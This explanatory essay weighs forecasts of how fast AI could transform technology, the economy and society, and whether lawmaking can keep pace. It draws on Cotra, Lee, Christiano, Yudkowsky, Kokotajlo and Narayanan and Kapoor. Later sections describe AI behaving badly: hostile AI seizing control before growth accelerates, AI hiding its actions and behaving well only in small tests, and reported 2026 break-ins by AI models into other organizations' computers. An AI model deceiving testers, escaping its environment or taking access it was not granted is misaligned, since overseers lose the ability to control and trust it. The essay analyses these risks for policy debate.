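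He expects the largest gains in fields that consist almost entirely of thinking, such as pure mathematics and software, and modest ones in drug development and particle physics. AI research is somewhere in between. Claude already leads about a quarter of the work at Anthropic, but experiments there still need time on expensive chips.

However, the calculator and AlphaFold each took over one kind of task, so they are weaker evidence about an AI that could do most of a researcher's tasks and also run the laboratory through robots. Jones's own model allows enormous gains from such an AI. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how much of the work AI will be able to do.

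### Nanotechnology within two years?

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, expects AI to do nearly all the work of developing new technologies. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes her prediction that a vast population of superhuman AI agents would invent technologies far faster than people could. She thinks that a year or two into that process, they would probably develop "truly sci-fi technologies like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology" (machines that build things with atomic precision).

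Cotra told the podcaster Rob Wiblin in October 2025 that the world of 2050 could be as different from today's as today's is from that of hunter-gatherers. People who share her view point to the long-run rise in economic growth, which rough estimates put at 0.1 percent a year in 3000 BC and about 2 percent in the richest countries today. More people produced more ideas, and better technology allowed the world to feed more people. If AI and robots could do everything needed to make more AI and robots, this loop could start again and run much faster.

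Economists who expect slower change reply that growth in those countries has stayed near 2 percent a year for about 150 years. Electricity, television and computers all arrived in that time without raising the growth rate. Both arguments concern whole economies, so neither shows how long a particular invention would take to develop.

A common shortcut, dividing the time people would need by the speed of the AI, assumes that AI can speed up all of the work. The essay *The future will be weirder than that* suggests that people might develop self-replicating space probes within 500 years, and that AI working 100 times as fast could therefore do it in about five. If AI could speed up only 90 percent of the work, development would take about 55 years.

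Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues for a smaller acceleration, a century of technological progress in a decade. Under the formula, even that requires AI to speed up steps that account for more than 90 percent of development time, unless it can also avoid some of the remaining steps.

Epoch AI thinks it plausible that AI could automate AI research and then improve very quickly. But it objects that almost nobody has worked out how hard it would then be to develop nanotechnology or a fast spacecraft, even for a billion excellent researchers. It proposes that people choose one technology, state exactly what the AI can do and what equipment it controls, and then estimate how long development would take.

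Such studies have sometimes worked. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuels could carry a rocket into space, 41 years before one got there. Epoch AI admits it picked successful examples. Tsiolkovsky's calculation also showed only that space travel was possible, not how long it would take.

#### Solar power that doubles in weeks

Epoch AI could find only one public study of the kind it wants, by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. In part 4 of *The AI industrial explosion* (2026), Binder asks how fast solar power could grow if robots did all the work. A solar panel has to produce as much energy as it took to make before it can supply the energy for another. If a panel takes 100 units of energy to make and produces 10 a day, this takes ten days, and panels can't multiply faster than that.

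Today's large solar installations take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to build them. Binder designed a much lighter system, with panels that last one year instead of 25, and calculated that it could do this in about ten days, including the energy for storage and 1,000 kilometers of power lines. After accounting for the factories and the delays in building them, he found that capacity could double every 16 days, which would increase it a thousandfold in less than half a year. His other designs had doubling times of roughly ten days to a month.

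These figures are upper limits on growth once the technology works. They assume plentiful robots, a type of solar cell that is not yet in large-scale use, and decades of engineering advances. Binder does not estimate how long AI would need to make those advances. The figures also cover only the energy industry. For the whole economy, using production methods that already exist or have existed, he estimates a doubling time of about a year, according to Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*.

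Binder's work applies more to the years after launch than to the years before it. Robots that could build factories in weeks might remove most of the 18 years solar power took in Germany to go from launch to a fifth of its peak use. The 37 years before launch would shrink only as much as AI could speed up the research.

#### Where the robots would come from

The journalist Timothy B. Lee doubts that enough robots will exist soon. In a conversation with Cotra, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he estimates it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a prototype with all of a person's physical abilities to a hundred million or more affordable, easily repaired robots. He recalls writing six years earlier that Starship's delivery robots, which are little more than boxes on wheels, seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still absent from most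 places.

Cotra replies that manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year. She thinks their software limits them more than their hardware does. If she is right, better AI could make existing robots useful almost at once, and factories would already have begun to increase production.

They also disagree about know-how that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared, leaving only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. Cotra expects companies to train AI on this knowledge because it is so valuable, and later systems to learn quickly by trial and error. But each physical trial in a chip factory takes time, so her answer depends on AI needing few of them.

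Cotra also suggests that AI might not need many robots. A superhuman system could direct people and machines in biology laboratories to develop tiny devices that copy themselves, as bacteria do. That route would avoid the slow growth of the robot industry, but it would first require laboratory research of unknown length.

Cotra thinks it more likely than not that within ten years AI and robots could maintain themselves and keep growing without human help. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 percent within twenty years. Testing whether today's robot hands can do skilled work with better software could settle part of their disagreement fairly soon.

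## Do the historical figures show that AI could outrun those who govern it?

Cotra and Lee disagree about what AI and robots will be able to do in ten or twenty years. Governments have to decide much sooner whether their usual pace of lawmaking is fast enough. People have drawn two opposite answers from the history of technology. One is that AI could outrun the rules:

1. A company can launch a new AI product within months.
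2. A new rule takes years.
3. A product can have serious effects soon after its launch.
4. So serious effects can come before the rule.

The other is that governments will have time to respond:

1. New technologies have taken decades to matter.
2. AI will spread at a similar pace.
3. Governments can make rules within decades.
4. So the rules can come before the serious effects.

It is easier to argue that AI could outrun regulation than to argue that there will be time to regulate it, because a single harmful product that reaches the market before there is a rule for it would be enough. Anyone who says there will be time has to rule out every such product. But AI could outrun regulation even if the chance of serious harm were tiny, so this conclusion can't show how much a government should do.

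### Can harm come before the rule?

Companies can launch some AI products within months. OpenAI published the system cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 only 75 days apart. But that speed depends on already having most of the parts, and Waymo's driverless taxis took decades to reach the market.

New rules usually take years, as the EU's AI Act and most American workplace safety standards did. But California's SB 53 took only about a year, and Italy could act against ChatGPT within days because it already had a suitable law. Medicines can't spread before the main rule applies to them, because their makers need approval to sell them.

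The studies of past technologies help least with the claim about serious effects, because they measured sales and use, not harm. Individual cases give mixed evidence. In 1937 a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 Americans before any law required its maker to test it, but asbestos took 10 to 40 years to make people ill.

ChatGPT spread faster than the rules for it. It had close to a billion weekly users when the European Commission gained the power to enforce its rules for general-purpose models in August 2026. This shows that a government can't count on having AI-specific rules in force before a product becomes popular. It doesn't prove that serious harm came before the rules, and laws on privacy and competition applied to ChatGPT from the start.

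### Does a slow technology give governments time?

The 13 technologies that Gross and colleagues studied took a median of 32 years to go from invention to a fifth of their peak use. But a technology can matter long before that. Personal computers, for example, had many users before their sales took off.

AI also seems unlikely to spread at the usual pace. ChatGPT gained users far faster than the technologies in that study did. But many of those users rely on it very little, and companies have been slow to reorganize around AI.

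Having decades to make rules helps only if governments use the time. Britain fully banned asbestos a century after the first official warning about it. The EU started work on its AI rules two years before ChatGPT appeared, but its first draft had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Even a slow technology can therefore outrun a government that isn't paying attention, and a government that starts early can still miss the product that turns out to matter.

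### What happens during a five-year rule

Suppose a government needs five years to make a rule. The US Environmental Protection Agency seems to take about that long, and five years will also separate ChatGPT's launch from the date when the EU's rules for most high-risk uses apply. To estimate whether a new technology would arrive first, a forecaster can count how many past ones arrived within five years:

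| Past cases | Period counted | Finished within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that combine existing parts, such as the iPod | project start to launch | nearly all |
| Household products (Kohli and colleagues) | last patent to substantial sales | 14 of 32 |
| American markets (Bayus and colleagues) | launch to sales takeoff | 5 of 30, all in under five years |
| Energy and consumer technologies (Gross and colleagues) | invention to launch | 2 of 13 |
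| The same 13 technologies | launch to a fifth of peak use | 1 of 13 |
| The same 13 technologies | invention to a fifth of peak use | none of 13 |

No survey gives an exact count for projects like the iPod, but even the "radical" projects in the 2021 survey of product managers typically took 52 weeks. Judging by those projects, a new product nearly always reaches the market before the rule is in place, but judging by the time from the invention of power plants and televisions, it rarely does.

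The result also depends on how long the rule takes to make. The two technologies that reached the market in time, the LCD television and the compact fluorescent bulb, each took exactly five years. A rule that took four years would have been finished before any of the 13 technologies reached the market. In eight years, about the average for American workplace safety standards, the cash machine and at least half of the household products would also have reached the market.

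These counts make governments look quicker to respond than they are, because they start the clock for the rule on the same day as the clock for the product. Officials don't begin drafting when an inventor files a patent. They usually wait for a sign of trouble, which may come only after launch. The counts also make technology look too fast, because the samples leave out the many inventions that never reach the market.

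In the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander uses a parody to illustrate how easily such comparisons can go wrong. In a game of "reference class tennis", one player says that AI will be slow because the Industrial Revolution was slow, and the other says that it will be fast because the atomic bomb went from impossible to city-destroying in a day. By the end, one is arguing that AI will be slow because its metal case makes it like a turtle, and the other that it will be fast because it is dangerous and powerful, like a tiger.

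A forecaster can do better by asking why past cases were fast or slow. The most useful questions about a new product are whether its parts already work, whether it needs new factories or networks, whether a regulator must approve it, and whether it already has users. The answers differ between kinds of AI.

#### An update to an existing model

Most of a model update's parts already work, which was also the iPod's main advantage. Unlike the iPod, an update reaches people without their having to buy or install anything, so the top row of the table is the best match. A company that released a new version every 75 days would release about 24 of them during a five-year rule-making process. A rule about one named model would be out of date before it took effect, but a rule covering every model with a certain ability might still work.

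#### A new kind of AI

Some future AI may depend on a research idea that nobody has had yet. The closest comparison in the table is the time from invention to launch, which was within five years for only 2 of 13 technologies. But most of those technologies needed new factories or networks, whereas a new kind of AI could run in existing data centers and reach people through existing apps.

The transformer, which made today's language models possible, went from a working translation system to a commercial service for developers in about three years. One case isn't enough to set a base rate, but the transformer is a much closer comparison for a new AI method than a gas plant is. A new method therefore seems more likely than not to launch within five years of its first working version. Studies of finished inventions can't settle how long researchers will need to build that first version.

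#### A machine that AI designs

A new machine needs materials, tests and factories even if AI designs it quickly. In the energy study, the median time from invention to launch was 18 years. AI would have to do 72 percent of that work instantly to cut the time to five years, according to the speed-up formula. That might be possible for a machine that engineers can test in simulation, but not for one that has to run for years before anyone knows whether it is safe.

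Manufacturers would then have to build the machines, possibly in large numbers, before they had much effect. Airliners and medicines also need a regulator's approval before sale, and better design alone doesn't secure it. A company that builds a machine only for its own use may not need approval.

### Will the economy give a warning?

Governments might not need to forecast any of this if there were a clear sign before AI became dangerous. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects economic growth to be that sign. He predicts that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. According to Astral Codex Ten, output now doubles about every 25 years, or grows 2.8 percent a year. Doubling in four years would require growth of 19 percent a year, which most people would notice.

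Christiano reasons that companies want to profit from AI at every stage. Before anyone can build a system powerful enough to take over the world, somebody will be able to build a slightly weaker one, which would still be extremely valuable. Its owner would sell it, and the economy would grow faster.

One objection is that products take years to spread, so the dangerous system might exist before the weaker one had much effect on growth. Christiano answers that AI products will have much shorter development cycles than earlier products. He expects today's AI to be slow to deploy, and deployment to get faster as AI becomes more powerful. If he is right, AI products will take less time than the historical figures suggest, which is partly good news because the warning would be visible sooner.

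#### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, thinks there may be no such warning. In an online debate (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he argued that regulation delays useful products but not a dangerous prototype. A company that could build a world-ending AI could use the same technology to make a true self-driving car, he said, but the world would end a few years before regulators approved the car.

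He similarly argued that designing a vaccine in an hour would hardly help anyone get it sooner, because scientists can already design one in about a day. Moderna's work on its COVID-19 vaccine supports his point. If law and bureaucracy hold back most improvements, AI could become far more capable while growth stayed close to normal.

Christiano replied that self-driving cars would probably be common by then, so the company could just send them better software. He also listed factories, solar panels, robots, computer chips and mining equipment as areas where AI could raise output. He said some governments might block progress in all of these, but it was unlikely that every government would.

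Events since 2021 give each of them some support. Waymo can update its whole fleet at once, as Christiano's answer requires, but in August 2026 the fleet was still too small for an update to change much about how people travel.

#### Small improvements with large effects

Yudkowsky also doubts that a slightly weaker system always has a slightly weaker effect. He compares self-improving AI to the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor, where each generation of neutrons (particles that split atoms) produces the next. The multiplication factor is the size of each generation divided by the size of the one before.

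With a factor of 0.999, the reaction dies out, shrinking to about one 22,000th of its original size after 10,000 generations. With a factor of 1.001, it grows about 22,000-fold in the same number of generations. The two factors differ by only 0.2 percent, so someone who watched the reaction below the threshold could badly underestimate what would happen just above it.

Christiano accepts that AI will speed up its own development, but expects this to start slowly. He argues that if the final system could improve itself enormously in a day, a system built years earlier could have done so in a month. In his account, AI first doubles the speed of AI research as a whole. The next doubling might take six months, and the one after that three months.

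Even this gradual version would leave little time for ordinary lawmaking. If the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total is

12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + ... = 24 months.

Shortages of chips or electricity would probably interrupt the series, though nobody knows when. Still, two years is less than the 39 months the AI Act took. A four-year doubling of the economy would allow more time, but officials would first have to recognize that it had begun. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about whether there will be a warning, but they disagree much less about whether lawmaking at its usual pace would be fast enough.

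Christiano isn't certain of a gradual path either. Astral Codex Ten reports that he puts the chance of a fast takeoff, a sudden leap in AI's abilities, at about one in three. He told Yudkowsky that such a leap would be very likely if people held back from using AI in AI research for some unrelated reason and then changed their minds. So delaying the use of AI could make the later change more abrupt.

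By late 2026, AI was doing a growing share of the research at Anthropic, while its effect on productivity in the wider economy was still uncertain. Yudkowsky would expect progress inside AI companies to come first. But Christiano also expects AI research to speed up gradually, so this evidence doesn't yet strongly favor either view.

#### Losing control before growth speeds up

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, also thinks economic growth is a poor warning sign. He is concerned with the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. New AI abilities could cause both faster growth and a point of no return, but different abilities may cause each, and each follows after its own delay. He therefore sees no reason to expect the two to arrive together.

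In one of his scenarios, a human-level AI costs $10,000 for every hour of thinking. Few businesses can use it at that price, so it barely affects the economy, but it is clever enough to overcome the people who might stop it. In another, companies have invented excellent robots and self-driving cars but need years to deploy them. A hostile AI gains control before they finish, because defeating its opponents takes less time than rebuilding the economy around the new machines.

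Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output did not start growing much faster until around 1850. People in the conquered countries would have lost control of their future long before they could have seen a warning in growth figures.

The example shows that a large shift in power can come before fast growth. It is a poor guide to how fast such a shift could happen, because the conquests took centuries and needed fleets, ports and soldiers. Kokotajlo advises against relying heavily on such analogies, and he accepts that the point of no return could also come during or after the acceleration. He discussed the argument with Christiano, who was not convinced. But he only needs to show that control could plausibly be lost before growth speeds up, because a government that waits for the speed-up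 would then be taking a serious risk.

### Decades of adoption or a few eager users?

The most developed case for slow change is Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if AI research itself becomes very fast. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant.

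"AI as Normal Technology" separates the invention of an AI method from the development of products that use it and from people's decisions to adopt those products. Each stage has its own speed limit. A company may need to try a product in real workplaces to find its faults, and much of what its customers know isn't written down. Electricity did little for productivity until factories had reorganized around it, nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station.

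Safety concerns slow adoption further, because more complex models are harder to test and institutions hesitate to use them for important decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor helped compile a list of about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behavior, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old.

The AI Futures Project, known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress, disagrees. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the boldest users, not the most cautious, determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital that wants software to detect sepsis has to hold meetings, sign a contract and train its staff, but a doctor who wants a second opinion can just ask ChatGPT.

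The reply cites a study in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year, and a survey in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. A reader objected that the survey covered only doctors who already used language models, which would make the figure far too high for the profession as a whole. Both figures also include anyone who uses AI at all, however little, so they don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's point that most people use it lightly.

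But light use can still have large effects when the user is powerful, so hours of use are a poor measure of influence in such cases. An official could choose a tariff after a single conversation with a chatbot. Some news reports in 2025 suggested that the US government had done roughly this, pointing out that several popular models recommended a formula similar to the government's when people asked. The government denied it.

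The AI Futures Project cares most about adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies have skilled staff and few rules to slow them down, so they avoid most of the usual obstacles to adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because so much of it is secret. Their evidence about hospitals and factories may be right without covering the users their critics worry about.

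Second Thoughts suggests two more ways in which AI could spread faster than earlier technologies did. Those technologies forced companies to reorganize work, but a flexible enough AI might adapt to existing jobs. And a few firms or countries that ignored the usual caution could outcompete the rest, as Uber did when it disregarded taxi laws. Both are possible, but companies reorganized slowly up to 2026, which suggests that AI had not yet become that flexible.

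Narayanan and Kapoor call slow regulation a problem even if AI spreads no faster than other technologies, and their essay does not claim that governments have plenty of time. They want officials to track how quickly people adopt new uses of AI. They also recommend "resilience", which means preparing in advance to limit the damage from unforeseen events. Examples include early warning systems, accident reports and more technical experts in government.

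### Does serious harm need wide use?

The case for slow change depends on the idea that AI does most of its harm after many people have started to use it. The case for fast change often uses the same idea, for example when someone treats the growth of ChatGPT as evidence of danger. But some kinds of harm need few users or none, and the relevant period differs for each:

| How the harm arises | Example | Period that matters | Likely length |
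|---|---|---|---|
| Many people or firms rely on AI | job losses across an industry | launch to widespread use | years to decades |
| One user or one copy does the damage | a criminal uses a model to attack a power company | launch to first misuse | possibly days |
| The system does damage before release | a model breaks out of a test and into other computers | first working version to first internal use | possibly no time at all |

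The long durations in the historical studies apply only to the first row. Job losses, dependence on a few companies and damage to public trust all grow as a technology spreads, so governments can watch these harms develop and change course. Speed alone won't prevent governments from responding, though they may still do so too late, as they did with asbestos.

Slow adoption offers little protection against the second kind of harm, because one criminal can misuse a new model even if most companies ignore it. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that the best defenses are outside the model. Email filters can block fraudulent messages whoever wrote them, and companies can use AI to find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them. The second defense works if defenders get the model early enough, which is why Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners first,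 but it works less well if repairs take months and attacks take hours.

A single accident can also lead to better rules. In the Flash Crash of 2010, American share prices plunged, and automated trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which stop trading when prices move too far. They could learn from the crash because markets recovered, but this method wouldn't work for a failure too large to recover from.

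#### Harm from inside the laboratory

The case in the last row of the table has now occurred. The break-ins by AI models that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 happened without a launch, a customer or a sales takeoff, so no one could have foreseen them by counting users.

These break-ins were far less serious than a loss of control over society, and the companies discovered and reported them. The incidents show that damage can occur before release, but they don't show that such damage can be catastrophic.

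Narayanan and Kapoor think that catastrophe by this route is unlikely because organizations test a system on small tasks before they trust it with important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them or broke traffic laws, its owner would switch it off long before giving it any real power. The 2026 incidents weaken this argument somewhat, since the models reached other organizations' computers without anyone deciding to trust them with access.

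Yudkowsky objects that a sufficiently capable AI would behave well in the small tests. In the debate, he contrasts an AI that can hide 95 percent of what it is doing, which has a reason to wait because people might catch it, with one that can hide everything, which has a reason to act. People might then have no series of small accidents to learn from, even if the AI's abilities had grown steadily.

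Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internal workings, which a deceptive human adversary would never allow, and they can use other AI systems to help detect lies. The historical figures for dishwashers, televisions and chatbots cannot show whether these methods will keep up with more capable models, because that is a technical question.

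"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic loss of control a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research could show the true risk to be zero. It also rejects attempts to put a probability on that risk, because there is no useful reference class. It does use past technologies to predict how fast AI will spread, which is consistent because history has many examples of technologies spreading but none of a technology escaping human control. For the same reason, a long record of slow diffusion is weak evidence that a loss of control won't happen.

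The AI Futures Project compares this dispute with one from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. On March 3, 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two groups. "Growthers" saw cases rising exponentially and expected a global disaster, and they turned out to be right. "Base-raters" pointed out that the world rarely changes so fast, and doubted the worst forecasts even when they couldn't say what was wrong with them.

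One example can't show that growthers are usually right, and the AI Futures Project itself mentions the false alarm over Halley's Comet in 1910. But people in 2020 could check a specific mechanism, a contagious virus that had already spread too far to contain easily. Before an AI model has any customers, developers and outside evaluators can likewise check whether it can escape a test environment, hide what it is doing, and improve itself without help.
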